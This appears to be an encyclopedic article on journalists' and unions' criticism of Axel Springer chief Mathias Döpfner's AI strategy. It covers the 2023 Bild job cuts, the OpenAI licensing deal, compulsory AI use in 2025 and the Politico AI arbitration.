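# Criticism of Mathias Döpfner's AI strategy by journalists and unions

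## Job cuts and the charge that AI was a pretext, 2023

Mathias Döpfner is the chief executive of Axel Springer, a Berlin media group that owns the German tabloid Bild, the broadsheet Welt, and the American news sites Politico and Business Insider. Since early 2023 he has told his staff that artificial intelligence will either improve journalism or replace it. He has linked several decisions to that view, including job cuts, a contract that lets OpenAI use the group's articles, and later a requirement that employees use AI. Journalists' unions in Germany and the United States have objected. The dispute began at Bild and Welt.

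Döpfner, a former music journalist, had by then spent years moving the group from print to digital. Digital products brought in 1 percent of its revenue in 2006, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, which credits much of the later growth to online classified advertising. W&V's *Axel Springer kündigt Stellenabbau bei "Bild" und "Welt" an* puts 2022 revenue at about €3.9 billion and profit at about €750 million, with more than 95 percent of the profit from digital business. The group employed about 18,000 people, 3,400 of them journalists. The American investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR) had become a shareholder in 2019. It still held 35.6 percent in June 2023, according to The Irish Times' *German tabloid Bild cuts 200 staff and embraces AI* (2023).

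The Deutscher Journalisten-Verband (DJV) and Verdi represent most of the German journalists in this dispute. The DJV, the German Journalists' Association, is both a union and a professional body. Verdi is a large service-sector union that includes a journalists' union, the dju. The argument that AI was a pretext came mostly from Christoph Schmitz, who was responsible for media on Verdi's national executive, and Matthias von Fintel, a Verdi spokesman.

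### The letter of February 2023

On 28 February 2023 Döpfner wrote to his staff that AI could make independent journalism better than ever, "or simply replace it". DW's *Axel Springer to cut jobs, warns AI could replace journalism* (2023) reported that he expected computers to soon overtake human journalists at the "aggregation of information", meaning gathering and summarising news. He thought publishers would therefore have to depend on exclusive news, commentary and investigations, and that working out the "true motives" behind events would remain a job for people.

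In the letter, Döpfner also announced "significant job reductions" in production, layout, proofreading and administration, without giving a number, and offered voluntary severance. He promised to spare the "journalistic core" of reporters, authors and specialist editors, but added that this was no job guarantee. He said results in the German media business had to improve by around €100 million within three years, through higher revenue as well as lower costs, though some reports described the figure as a savings target.

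Döpfner's stated goal was "digital only", an end to the printed newspapers. In its public announcement the same day, Axel Springer (2023) quoted him as saying that print was "still profitable today" and that the full switch would take a few more years. That admission is relevant to everything the unions said afterwards. Döpfner described newspaper production as a by-product that would become "more and more technically supported and automated", which gives a reason for cutting layout staff. But the €100 million profit target depended little on this, and would make just as much sense if his letter had not mentioned AI.

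### The cuts at Bild

Management announced the first large cuts on 19 June 2023, telling Bild's staff that the paper would reduce its regional editions from 18 to 12, close regional offices, and produce the remaining editions from Berlin. "This sounds brutal and it is," editor-in-chief Marion Horn told a staff meeting.

The rival Frankfurter Allgemeine reported that Bild would cut about 200 jobs. Axel Springer confirmed only a figure in the low three digits, according to CNN's *Germany's biggest newspaper is cutting 20% of jobs* (Cooban, 2023). The proportion is also uncertain. CNN put Bild's staff at about 1,000, which makes the cut a fifth. *Quartalsbericht 2/23 zur Medienwirtschaft* (Hautsch, 2023), a quarterly survey for Verdi's media magazine, gave 1,200 posts, while The Irish Times reported a cut of nearly a third of the staff.

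Most of the controversy came from a sentence in the email to staff saying that the company was parting with colleagues whose tasks "AI and/or processes" would replace in the digital world, and with others who could not find a place in the new set-up "with their current capabilities". According to excerpts in The Decoder's *Axel Springer announces first AI-related layoffs* (2023), the email also announced an "AI offensive" and predicted that AI would very soon "completely take over the layout of the printed newspaper". The jobs of editorial directors, page editors, proofreaders, secretaries and photo editors would "no longer exist as they do today", according to a passage quoted in DW's *AI* (2023).

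A Bild spokesperson later told CNN that the job losses had "nothing to do with the use of AI" and that AI would only support journalists in their work.

### Verdi's argument

Schmitz had made the core of the charge in February, when he said Axel Springer was acting "without economic necessity and with a view to exaggerated profit expectations", and at the expense of journalistic diversity within the company.

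Von Fintel explained the union's reasoning the following month in an interview with the weekly Jungle World (Winter 2023, *Zeugt nicht von verlegerischem Ehrgeiz*). He said Döpfner's announcement mixed three matters: the move from paper to digital, the staff a digital newsroom needs, and the presence of a financial investor that expects high returns. Verdi believed the investor's presence explained most of the decision. It argued that the titles were profitable and that the publisher was not in financial distress, with higher returns than is usual in retail or manufacturing. In the union's view, nothing forced the cuts, and the company was raising its return by offering readers less.

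Jens Winter, who conducted the interview, objected that Axel Springer claimed to be heading off future losses on print, not to be losing money on it already. Von Fintel granted that printed papers would matter less and less, and said Verdi had long urged publishers to give away less of their work online. But he complained that Döpfner used *Wortwolken* ("clouds of words"), such as digitisation and artificial intelligence, to describe what was at its core a decision to make journalism with fewer people. He said the choice between paper and screen was separate from how many journalists to employ, and doubted that a smaller staff could do the same work.

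Döpfner himself had conceded that print was still profitable at the time. But the group's €750 million profit is weaker evidence than the unions made it out to be. If more than 95 percent of profit came from digital business, then everything else in the group, including printed newspapers, earned less than about €40 million a year. Neither Schmitz nor von Fintel gave a separate profit figure for Bild or Welt.

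The group's results for the first half of 2023 helped Verdi's case. Less than a month after the Bild announcement, it reported that adjusted operating earnings had risen by 12.8 percent, while revenue had grown by only 1.4 percent. Hautsch compared the group with the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, which was also cutting staff, by about 400 jobs, but had made a loss of €49 million in 2022.

The claim about KKR rests on circumstantial evidence. The firm was certainly in a position to influence Axel Springer, since its European co-head, Philipp Freise, chaired the supervisory board. In September 2019, a month after KKR became the largest shareholder, Döpfner announced job cuts that would fall mainly on the newspapers, saying that "where we have declining sales we must restructure and cut jobs" (Reuters, *Axel Springer plans layoffs after KKR becomes biggest shareholder*, 2019). This is probably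 the best single piece of evidence for the pretext charge, because it shows him cutting jobs at the same two papers three years before ChatGPT, without citing AI. But it fits Döpfner's own account nearly as well, since the falling print sales he blamed in 2019 were still falling in 2023. No published document shows that KKR asked for either round of cuts.

Von Fintel's distinction between giving up paper and cutting staff is persuasive up to a point. A publisher can go digital without losing its reporters, but it can hardly close six printed editions and keep everyone who laid them out unless it finds them other work, which is what the DJV demanded.

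### The DJV's objection

DW's report on the February letter included a reaction from Verdi but not from the DJV. In June the DJV's chairman, Frank Überall, attacked the Bild cuts in quite different terms from Verdi's. The European Federation of Journalists collected the German reactions in a statement, which NUNS, a Serbian journalists' association, republished as *Germany*. In it, Überall said that Bild was still the group's profit earner, and that for Döpfner to "slaughter the group's cash cow" was antisocial towards the staff and "economically extremely stupid". He argued that with less regional reporting, Bild would serve its readers less well and lose some of them. He wanted no one laid off and everyone affected given another job within the group.

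Überall argued that the plan would lose money, whereas Verdi thought its whole purpose was to make more. Both could be right if the owners wanted quick returns and did not care about later ones, but neither union said so explicitly. These objections were not about AI, but Schmitz did address it in the same statement. He said that AI could not take over human creativity or journalistic responsibility, and that digital journalism needed more colleagues in the newsroom because there were more channels to fill.

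The DJV had set out its general view of AI in a position paper in April 2023, two months before the Bild email. It wrote that media companies must not use AI to cut journalists' jobs and should avoid fully automated production and distribution of news. It also called for each company to appoint someone to check that its use of AI followed the rules, and for journalists to be trained in using the tools. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Beschäftigte im Journalismus* (Steinhau, Binder and colleagues, 2024) quotes these demands and notes that none of the newsroom guidelines it examined, including the DJV's, was legally binding. The DJV could therefore say that Axel Springer's email violated its principles, but it could not enforce them.

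The criticism was aimed at managers' motives for using AI, never at the technology itself. In *Es tut mir leid, KI, das kann ich nicht tun* (March 2024), DJV chairman Mika Beuster praised software that transcribes interviews and searches large leaks of documents. He objected to managers with "dollar or euro signs in their eyes", who saw the same software as a way to save money. The *KI Reifegrad Report 2025*, by the German newspaper publishers' association BDZV and Retresco, a company that sells AI to the media, later supported his point about savings. It found that the share of media companies hoping for cost savings from AI had doubled.

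### Döpfner's case

Döpfner defended the cuts on the grounds that a newspaper should restructure before it starts making losses. Bild's print sales had fallen by 76 percent in two decades, to 1.1 million copies, while its app had more than 600,000 paying users. Early in 2023 he had warned that without radical change the survival of both Bild and Welt was in question. He was also open about wanting more profit. He said the freedom to do critical journalism "depends on economic success", which directly answers the accusation that profit was the real motive.

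The other half of the defence was that software could lay out the pages and the publisher would spend the savings on reporters. The plan is reasonable and would answer much of Verdi's complaint if the company carried it out. The February announcement promised investment "first and foremost in journalistic quality" but did not specify an amount or a number of new reporting jobs.

The plans for Bild's Hamburg edition fit the promise badly. Hautsch reported that from 2024 the edition would cut its local coverage from the usual three pages to one, plus a page of sport. Six journalists would have to be enough, and "Kollegin KI" (colleague AI) would do the layout. The picture desk and the secretariat would also lose staff. AI would take over a production task, as Döpfner had said it would, but local reporting would shrink at the same time.

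### Which jobs could AI explain?

No published figure divides the roughly 200 jobs between those lost to AI and those lost to the closing of editions and offices, but most of the cuts the company described can be explained without AI. Offices such as those in Dresden and Cologne were closed because the company no longer wanted to pay for them. The surviving offices lost their senior managers because Berlin took over the management. The Times of Israel's *German tabloid Bild to cut 200 jobs in digital shift* reports that posts were also cut in publishing and marketing, where the email to staff referred to products and projects that would never be profitable again.

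It is harder to judge whether AI was a pretext for cutting page editors, proofreaders and photo editors. Software could plausibly take over their tasks, as the email said, but they also lose work when six editions disappear and one central desk produces the other twelve. The phrase "AI and/or processes" covers both causes but does not show how much each contributed, and a "process" can be as simple as using one page layout everywhere. The claim about layout was also only a prediction. Nine months later Beuster wrote that programs for building newspaper pages were still rather clumsy and needed a lot of preparatory work. Beuster had an interest in saying so, but if that is even roughly right, AI cannot have been doing the work of many layout staff in the summer of 2023, and some of them would have been leaving before it could replace them.

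The company's denial makes its position worse because it contradicts the email. If the cuts had nothing to do with AI, management had no good reason to tell departing staff that AI was replacing their tasks, and von Fintel's description, clouds of words, is fair. If the email was right, the spokesperson's denial was wrong. A more charitable reading is that the 200 jobs were part of the regional restructuring and the lines about AI concerned a later stage. But the email does not distinguish between the two stages, and its recipients could not tell which one they belonged to.

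The only evidence of how other journalists saw the matter comes from interviews that Steinhau and colleagues conducted in early 2024 with 19 people, 17 of them journalists, for a foundation close to the German unions. Some thought publishers were using AI to justify cuts they would have made anyway, and interviewees often cited Axel Springer as an example. The study is not presented as representative, and it does not independently support Verdi's view because von Fintel was one of the interviewees. Relatively few interviewees expected AI to lead to job losses in their own newsrooms.

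In the interview, von Fintel also argued that Verdi was free to demand negotiations over AI that replaces jobs. German unions may not strike over matters that a current collective agreement already settles, but he said this restriction did not cover these AI tools because nobody knew of them when the existing agreements were signed. His argument is a little hard to square with the talk of word clouds, because a union does not need an agreement on a threat that is only rhetoric. The two positions are compatible if AI was a poor explanation for the 2023 cuts but a likely cause of later ones.

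By June 2024 Döpfner was giving a different account from the one in the email. At the NOAH technology conference he asked himself whether AI would take journalists' jobs and answered that "what we can see is exactly the opposite", according to MediaPost's *Axel Springer's Mathias Doepfner Says AI Will Not Cause Job Losses*. He said the group could now do things it could never afford when it had to rely on big teams of journalists. That is a claim about output, and a company can publish more with fewer people. Whether he was right about jobs depends partly on who counts as a journalist. Reporters may well have been safe from AI in 2024, but the page editors at Bild were also editorial staff, and a year earlier the company had told them that software would soon do their work.

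## The OpenAI licensing deal and its critics, December 2023 to 2024

On 13 December 2023, six months after the email to Bild's staff, Axel Springer announced a licensing deal with OpenAI, the American developer of the chatbot ChatGPT. Under such a deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles. The dispute at Bild had been about Axel Springer's own use of AI software, but the group would now also supply a company that makes it. Journalists at the group's American titles objected within days.

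### What OpenAI bought

The contract covers two uses of the articles, training and display. In training, a company builds an AI model by having it learn patterns from large amounts of text. For display, according to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), ChatGPT users would receive summaries of selected news from Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt, including paywalled articles, with attribution and links to the full text. Unlike training, display can send readers to the publisher's site. OpenAI can also stop displaying the summaries when the contract ends, but a model already trained on the articles retains what it learned.

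Axel Springer spokesperson Julia Sommerfeld told The Verge that ChatGPT would have access to Business Insider's paid articles but not to subscription stories on Politico Pro, according to OODA Loop's *Politico, Business Insider parent Axel Springer inks deal with OpenAI*. A spokesperson also told Confino (2023), for *Sam Altman's OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer*, that the contract did not provide for AI-written articles on the group's own news sites.

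Neither company published the price. Cullen and Davalos, in *OpenAI to pay Axel Springer SE tens of millions*, cited a person with direct knowledge of a three-year deal worth "tens of millions of euros", without saying whether that was the total or the annual figure. The Financial Times then reported that it was tens of millions a year. According to The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI license agreement is worth "tens of millions"* (2023), the newspaper also reported a one-time payment for older articles, regular fees for current ones, possible extra income from popular stories, and no exclusivity. If the Financial Times was right and the fee was, say, €30 million a year, it would be less than 1 percent of the group's 2022 revenue. It would still look large beside the €100 million improvement Döpfner wanted in the German media business's results, although the American titles presumably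 earned part of the fee.

A three-year term from signing would end in mid-December 2026. Neither company appears to have announced a renewal, a change of terms or an early end by the start of that month. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), a running list of such contracts, still included the deal in June 2026 and noted no renewal. OpenAI did renew its agreement with Future, a publisher of specialist titles, which announced the renewal on 3 December (Future, 2026).

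### Consent and pay

Four Business Insider employees told WIRED that they had learned of the deal when the public did (*Journalists Had 'No Idea' About OpenAI's Deal to Use Their Stories*, 2023). One person who attended a staff meeting that day said the deal was "a very quick line item". The PEN Guild, which represented about 280 workers at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, said nobody had consulted or informed it about "the decision to have robots summarize our work".

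Sommerfeld did not contest any of this in her replies to WIRED. She said the deal "benefits the journalists as well as the journalism" of the titles involved, by bringing their work to new audiences and helping the company prosper. Asked whether reporters would receive a share of the money, she said the deal's structure would not "infringe on any individual IP or copyright", which addressed the company's right to sell the articles but not who would be paid. American publishers usually own what their employees write on the job, so the company probably did not need anyone's permission. The journalists' complaint was about how an employer ought to behave. WIRED pointed out that staff could still negotiate for a share of the income. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, did not mention money and said only that her union was reviewing how best to "protect the integrity of the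 work our members produce".

Mike Masnick, editor of the technology policy site Techdirt, doubted that the deal would help reporters much. He said OpenAI's technology might benefit them "very indirectly", but the value was "not flowing into paychecks". Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism at Northwestern University, questioned whether a share would be worth having, because most artists on services such as Spotify receive very little.

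The comparison with Spotify fits this contract poorly, because Spotify divides its payments among an enormous number of musicians, while Axel Springer employed about 3,400 journalists. If OpenAI paid €30 million a year and the group passed on a tenth of it, each journalist would get almost €900 a year on average. That would not replace a secure job, but it is enough for a union to bargain over. However, the unions did not know the actual price, so they could not work out what to ask for. In November 2025 The NewsGuild's *Business Insider attempts AI reporter, human journalists push back* still described the contract as "secretive" and complained that the group had been quiet about it.

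Payment would not have satisfied every critic. The copyright activist Neil Turkewitz told WIRED that a writer who opposed AI training "should be able to say no". Axel Springer did not respond when the magazine asked whether its reporters could opt out. Letting individual writers opt out would be awkward for a publisher selling its whole output, but the group could have let them opt out of having their work displayed, as it was already withholding Politico Pro from display.

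### Credit for scoops

By June 2024 the Insider Union, which represents journalists at Business Insider, had complained in a letter to management that ChatGPT was undermining their work. The investigative reporter Katherine Long and other members signed the letter, which Deck (2024) made public on 13 June in *Business Insider's owner signed a huge OpenAI deal*. Management had presented ChatGPT to the journalists as a possible source of visits to the site, or at least of visibility for their reporting, according to the account of the letter quoted by Roush in *Business Insider union says ChatGPT is hurting its work*.

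Union members had asked ChatGPT about two Business Insider exclusives, one on sexual misconduct allegations against Barstool Sports founder Dave Portnoy and the other revealing that Elon Musk had fathered twins with an executive at his company Neuralink. ChatGPT linked to other outlets both times, according to Futurism's *ChatGPT Is Hallucinating Fake Article Links by One of Its Publishing Partners*. MediaPost's *'Business Insider' Reporters Say OpenAI Is Not Linking To Their Scoops* notes that the links for the Portnoy story went to versions by The Independent and Yahoo News that retold Business Insider's reporting. In other cases, ChatGPT produced made-up URLs for Business Insider articles. Members wrote that they could not get a direct link to their scoops "even when explicitly instructed to do so", and feared that OpenAI "may be downplaying rather than elevating our works".

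Deck checked the aggrieved reporters' evidence, which was thin because it consisted of a handful of examples they had chosen. He confirmed the invented links for Business Insider, then tested ten more publications with OpenAI contracts, including Politico, and found invented links for every one. In his second article, for Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers the news industry, he suggested that ChatGPT was predicting what an article's address would probably look like without looking it up. For one investigation in The Atlantic, it produced the right section, year and month, followed by plausible keywords and a number that belonged to no such article. The links it placed in parentheses while searching the web were right much more often, and it linked correctly to Politico's 2022 publication of the leaked Supreme Court opinion on abortion. Deck said his tests were not a full audit, so they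 show that the fault was common but do not establish its rate.

OpenAI answered that the promised version, with proper attribution and links, was "still in development and not yet available in ChatGPT". Judging by the public announcement, which gave no date for the links, this is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI had broken the contract. But it does little to answer the union, because six months after signing, the feature management had used to promote the deal to the newsroom had not started. OpenAI also declined to explain how the new features would stop ChatGPT from inventing web addresses.

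The explanation lost force once OpenAI had released a search feature. The journalist Katie Hignett quotes the company's statement to the Columbia Journalism Review that ChatGPT was helping 250 million weekly users discover good content through "clear links, and attribution". But Schwartz warned in *ChatGPT search can't find the real news* that unreliable links might cost OpenAI's partners more in lost traffic than their contracts brought in. The problem remained in 2026, when Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* reported a study in which ChatGPT covered news outlets' distinctive content in 54 percent of its responses but "almost never credited the originating newsroom". The result is for news outlets in general, and it is unclear how much better Axel Springer's titles fare.

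### Helping a company that replaces visits

Working links would have addressed the Insider Union's letter, but not WIRED's broader concern about Axel Springer's contract, that a reader who has just seen a good summary of an article has little reason to open it. If potential subscribers and occasional readers of Business Insider read summaries in ChatGPT instead, the site could lose both subscriptions and advertising. Including paid articles increases the risk, because ChatGPT can then give away the substance of what subscribers pay for. The exclusion of Politico Pro suggests that Axel Springer saw this danger, at least for a product that depends entirely on subscribers.

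Others made the argument about such deals in general. Axios reported in *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* that some unnamed publishers were holding back because they feared a "long-term power imbalance" with the technology companies. When The Atlantic signed with OpenAI in May 2024, one of its editors, Damon Beres, called the agreement "A Devil's Bargain" in the headline of an article that Slashdot described. Futurism wrote specifically about Business Insider, comparing its position to that of newsrooms that had reorganised around video at Facebook's urging and then lost many of their reporters.

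Sommerfeld drew the opposite lesson from the same history. She said that publishers had failed to make Google and Facebook pay when those companies were growing, and that Axel Springer was "still chasing those platforms for compensation". This time Axel Springer was paid at the start. She was right that this was an improvement, but the critics feared that the publisher would become dependent, which can happen even when the other company pays.

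Axel Springer also looked for other customers. In 2024 it expanded its partnership with Microsoft, but this spread the risk less than it seems to, because Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer. That year it also licensed its articles to ProRata, a start-up that promised to share half of its chatbot's subscription revenue with content owners. Columbia Journalism Review later noted a report that Meta had approached Axel Springer too.

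One weakness in the critics' case is that refusing to sign would not have kept readers on the site. ChatGPT could answer the union's question about Portnoy from other outlets' versions of the story, and copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. In August 2024, Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, told staff that its own contract with OpenAI had begun to make up for revenue lost as visits from search engines declined. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fees cover Axel Springer's losses, because neither Axel Springer nor OpenAI appears to have published how many visits ChatGPT sends to the publisher's titles or takes from them.

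### The effect on other publishers

One way an early sale can hurt other publishers is by setting a low price. When nobody knows what a news archive is worth to an AI company, later buyers cite the price in the first contract, and if it is low, other publishers will struggle to negotiate a higher one. Axel Springer could afford to sell cheaply because much of its growth had come from classified advertising, but a newspaper whose only business was journalism could not.

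The second way is through substitution. Several outlets usually report the same event, so each one that an AI company licenses reduces its need for the rest. In theory, this matters least for exclusives. But when Deck asked ChatGPT about the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, which the Financial Times had uncovered, it first cited sites that had retold the newspaper's reporting, including Markets Business Insider. OpenAI's features for partners were not yet running, so the contract did not cause this, but the result shows that Business Insider could benefit from the same behavior its union complained about.

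Critics who addressed Axel Springer's deal directly were more worried that it would prevent lawsuits than about its price. Masnick thought AI companies were "convincing publishers not to sue them" in return for some access to the technology, and expected others to repeat the strategy. The Decoder argued that the payment could silence an important potential opponent and retroactively legitimise OpenAI's probable past training on Axel Springer's articles. Gizmodo's *Publishers Give OpenAI Their Content for Top Spot in ChatGPT's Answers*, written about the Financial Times' deal in April 2024, described how OpenAI's contracts in general put pressure on holdouts. It took OpenAI's message to publishers to be that it would use their work anyway, so they should sign or "get left behind".

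Later events give the price argument little support. Press Gazette notes reports from 2024 that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. If Axel Springer received tens of millions of euros a year, its deal was worth far more. In May 2024 News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, signed a contract reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, so Axel Springer's deal had not held down the price for another large group. Smaller publishers may well have received worse offers, but no evidence links those offers to Axel Springer's terms.

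The prediction about lawsuits was half right. Axel Springer does not appear among the publishers that Press Gazette lists as suing OpenAI. But its outlets Politico and Business Insider joined a copyright suit against the Canadian AI start-up Cohere in February 2025, accusing it of using publishers' articles without permission. The contract also did not deter other publishers from suing OpenAI, which has faced about a dozen claims since the end of 2023, led by The New York Times.

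### The case for selling

The News Media Alliance, a trade association for more than 2,000 American newspapers and magazines, thought the deal would help its other members. Its chief executive, Danielle Coffey, called such agreements "a good start in setting benchmarks for payment". On this view, the first seller shows that news has a price, and later sellers can ask for at least as much.

A benchmark could also help publishers in court. American AI companies defend unpaid training as "fair use", an exception to copyright. Judges deciding whether it applies consider the harm to the market for the original work, and a publisher can more easily argue that it has lost income if other AI companies are paying for the same thing. Coffey had already told Axios that she did not consider taking articles without payment to be fair use.

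This argument has two weaknesses. A defendant can reply that it is circular, because a publisher has lost a fee only if the law required one. Axel Springer's contract is also a poor benchmark. It covered an archive, current articles and summaries of paid material as well as training, so even someone who knew the total could not say what OpenAI had paid for training alone. The total was also secret, and most of what other publishers could learn about it came from anonymous sources.

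Döpfner said little about money. In the announcement, he wrote of taking "quality, societal relevance and the business model of journalism to the next level". Confino recounts an interview Döpfner gave Fortune that summer, in which he repeated the idea from his February letter that AI would take over the aggregation of news. He wanted to make such changes "proactively", before AI forced them on the group, and to hire more investigative reporters, experts and "great writers".

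The contract fits that plan fairly well, since ChatGPT was to summarise the articles. But the plan depends on exclusive reporting keeping its value when anyone can get a summary of it, which requires readers to find out whose reporting it was. The Insider Union's letter is therefore as relevant to Döpfner's own strategy as to the journalists' pride in their work. If ChatGPT attributes a Business Insider investigation to Yahoo News, the investigative reporters he wanted to hire will earn him less than he expected.

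The deal was also consistent with the group's record on copyright. Axel Springer had campaigned for the 2013 German law that entitled press publishers to payment when search engines showed excerpts of their articles, and for a similar European Union rule adopted in 2019. It had also blocked OpenAI's software from collecting its articles before the two companies made the deal. A spokesperson told Confino that any further deals should likewise "value the role of journalistic IP". That record makes it hard to argue that Axel Springer simply gave in to OpenAI. However, the money from this contract went to Axel Springer, while a legal duty to pay could cover publishers too small for an AI company to negotiate with.

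## Compulsory AI use and the unions' response, 2025 to May 2026

By July 2025, Axel Springer had been licensing its articles to OpenAI for a year and a half. On 16 July, in a meeting streamed from Berlin to the whole group, Döpfner told employees that nobody had to justify using AI. "You only have to explain if you didn't use AI," he said, adding that this "shouldn't happen". Oliver Darcy reported the speech in *Axel Springer’s A.I. Edict* (2025), using an unlisted video of the meeting.

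It was the group's first such meeting since it had separated from its classified advertising business in a deal with KKR. KKR gave up its stake in the news titles under that deal, so the financial investor's demands that Verdi had blamed for the 2023 cuts cannot explain the 2025 policy. Döpfner himself wanted to double the company's value within five years, according to Xpert.Digital's *Artificial Intelligence in Journalism*. MediaPost's *Axel Springer Tells Staff They Only Have To Explain* reports that in June he had told 100 executives that "AI is the new digital" and called for a new high-margin business alongside journalism and marketing.

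### What Döpfner and Senst asked of staff

Döpfner gave no detailed policy at the July meeting, and his remark "You use AI how much you want" is hard to reconcile with the others he made there. According to TheWrap's *CEO of Europe’s Largest Publisher Mandates AI Use in Newsrooms*, he considered some AI errors inevitable, said the company would have to apologise for them, and told employees to "double- and triple-check" AI output. An error made with AI would count the same as any other. He also saw no need to tell readers when a reporter had used AI for an article, just as reporters do not mention using Google.

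Employees therefore had to justify not using AI, and also answer for anything that went wrong when they did use it. The second requirement is reasonable, since a newspaper can hardly excuse a false report by blaming its software. But checking takes time, and making sure that a summary of a long document is right requires reading the document. Döpfner's own example was a voice memo about a conference, which ChatGPT had turned into "the most perfect document I've ever sent". He could judge the result at a glance because he had dictated the memo, an advantage a reporter doesn't have when summarising someone else's court filing. In 2023 he had told CNN that fact-checking was among the "boring stuff" the company could delegate to bots, but two years later he was asking his staff to check the bots' work.

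Claudius Senst, an Axel Springer board member who ran the new "Premium Group" of Welt, Politico and Business Insider, later issued more specific instructions. According to Xpert.Digital, the website of a German consultancy that sells AI services, he told editors in an internal email to make ChatGPT their "standard for research, idea generation, and quick answers" and to use search engines only if its results were unconvincing. They were also to produce an AI prototype of every article, concept and presentation, automate every routine task, and run all finished content through an AI check. Senst added that the content was still "our work", so people remained responsible for it.

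Using ChatGPT before search engines is the most questionable of these instructions. A year earlier, members of the Insider Union had found ChatGPT crediting Business Insider's scoops to outlets that had only repeated them. ChatGPT's search has changed since then, but a reporter who begins with its answer still starts from a summary instead of the original source. The AI check is easier to defend because it could catch errors that a tired editor misses, provided that an editor still reads the article.

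### Beuster's objection

According to Xpert.Digital, DJV chairman Mika Beuster called AI a "job killer". He suspected that Axel Springer was using AI to replace journalists' work, not to support it, and said other media companies must not copy the model. He argued that generative AI could only repeat what people had already thought and said, whereas good journalism depended on human research. He added that readers and advertisers would not "spend money on robot journalism", so the publisher would lose in revenue what it saved on staff.

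He still accepted AI as "a welcome aid" where journalists had to analyse vast amounts of data.

Döpfner partly agreed, since he too reserved investigations and commentary for people. The two men disagreed about what a publisher would do with the time that AI saved. Senst's instructions do not resolve this disagreement, because they covered working methods and set no target for job cuts. Xpert.Digital describes the mood in the newsrooms as "at rock bottom" and reports that many journalists feared for their jobs, but its main evidence for replacement by AI is the 2023 email to Bild's staff.

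Beuster's prediction about revenue is harder to assess. Surveys may well find readers sceptical of AI-written news, especially about politics, but sceptical readers do not necessarily cancel their subscriptions. Döpfner's position on labelling also makes the prediction difficult to test, because readers cannot refuse to pay for "robot journalism" if they don't know which articles are AI-written. They would notice only if the articles became worse or contained obvious errors.

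On 29 May 2025 Business Insider's chief executive, Barbara Peng, told staff in a memo that the site would cut about 21 percent of its workforce. She promised a greater commitment to AI and wrote that more than 70 percent of employees already used the company's version of ChatGPT regularly. But the main reason she gave for the cuts was that much of the business depended on visits to the site, and the company had to be able to survive sharp falls in traffic that it could not control.

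That explanation differs from the one in the Bild email, which told people that AI would take over their tasks. Journalists can also lose their jobs because AI keeps readers away from news sites. Döpfner said in July that direct traffic to the group's sites had dropped significantly after Google began showing AI summaries of news. If he was right, a Business Insider employee could lose a job partly because of AI even though no software at the company could do that job. Making the remaining staff use ChatGPT would not bring those readers back, though it might help a smaller staff publish as much.

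### The Politico arbitration

The PEN Guild could challenge Politico's use of AI under its first contract with the company, which the union ratified in 2024. The contract required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. A separate clause required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes both provisions.

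The union accused Politico's management, not Döpfner, of breaking both clauses twice, and took the case to arbitration, in which a neutral person decides whether an employer has broken its contract with a union. The hearing opened on 11 July 2025, five days before Döpfner told the whole group to use AI.

The dispute began with Live Summaries, an AI feature that covered the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that October as they happened. Politico posted the unedited summaries near the top of its homepage, outside its normal publishing system. One contained the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The software also attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union said Politico then quietly removed the errors without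 following its usual corrections procedure.

In March 2025 Politico launched Report-Builder, a tool it had developed with the company CapitolAI. Subscribers to Politico Pro, its expensive service for lobbyists and other professionals, could use it to generate policy reports of about 500 words, with headlines and citations to articles by named Politico journalists. No editor reviewed the reports. One treated Roe v. Wade, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that established a right to abortion, as current law. The court had overturned it in 2022, a story that Politico had broken. The tool also made up lobbying causes for groups that did not exist. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* adds that the tool confused politicians with one another.

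The union chose these examples and gave no error rate, so they do not show how often either tool went wrong. Politico would have broken the oversight clause by publishing unsupervised summaries even if they were all accurate. The errors mattered because a competent political editor would have caught them quickly, which made the absence of an editor hard to defend.

NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* dates the union's first grievances to August 2024, so the union had already formally objected when Politico used Live Summaries again for the October debate. Politico launched Report-Builder five months later, again without the required notice.

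Politico argued that the journalists' contract did not cover either tool because both came from the company's technology and business side, according to *AI in Court*, an article by the Boston branch of the Democratic Socialists of America. This argument is stronger for Report-Builder than for Live Summaries. A research product for paying subscribers could plausibly belong to the business side, and rearranging published articles is not obviously "newsgathering". Live Summaries appeared on the homepage as coverage of a live political event, which is what reporters produce.

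Even for Report-Builder, though, the defence would have made the contract too easy to avoid. Politico could have assigned any AI tool to its product department and avoided both notice and oversight, however much the tool's output resembled journalism. The reports carried Politico's brand and cited its reporters by name, so subscribers had good reason to hold the newsroom responsible for them. Amos Laor, the local union's lawyer, made a similar point after the ruling, arguing that journalists' integrity affected their reputation and their ability to do their jobs. On that view, an unreliable tool can affect reporters' working conditions even if they never use it.

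The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor an opportunity to bargain over either tool, and had launched both without human oversight. He also found factual errors and missing context in the Live Summaries, and "glaring errors" in the reports. He wrote that AI clearly won if the goal was speed and accuracy was sacrificed, but that if accuracy and accountability were the baseline, AI "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The union's announcement lists his findings but does not include his answer to the argument about the business side.

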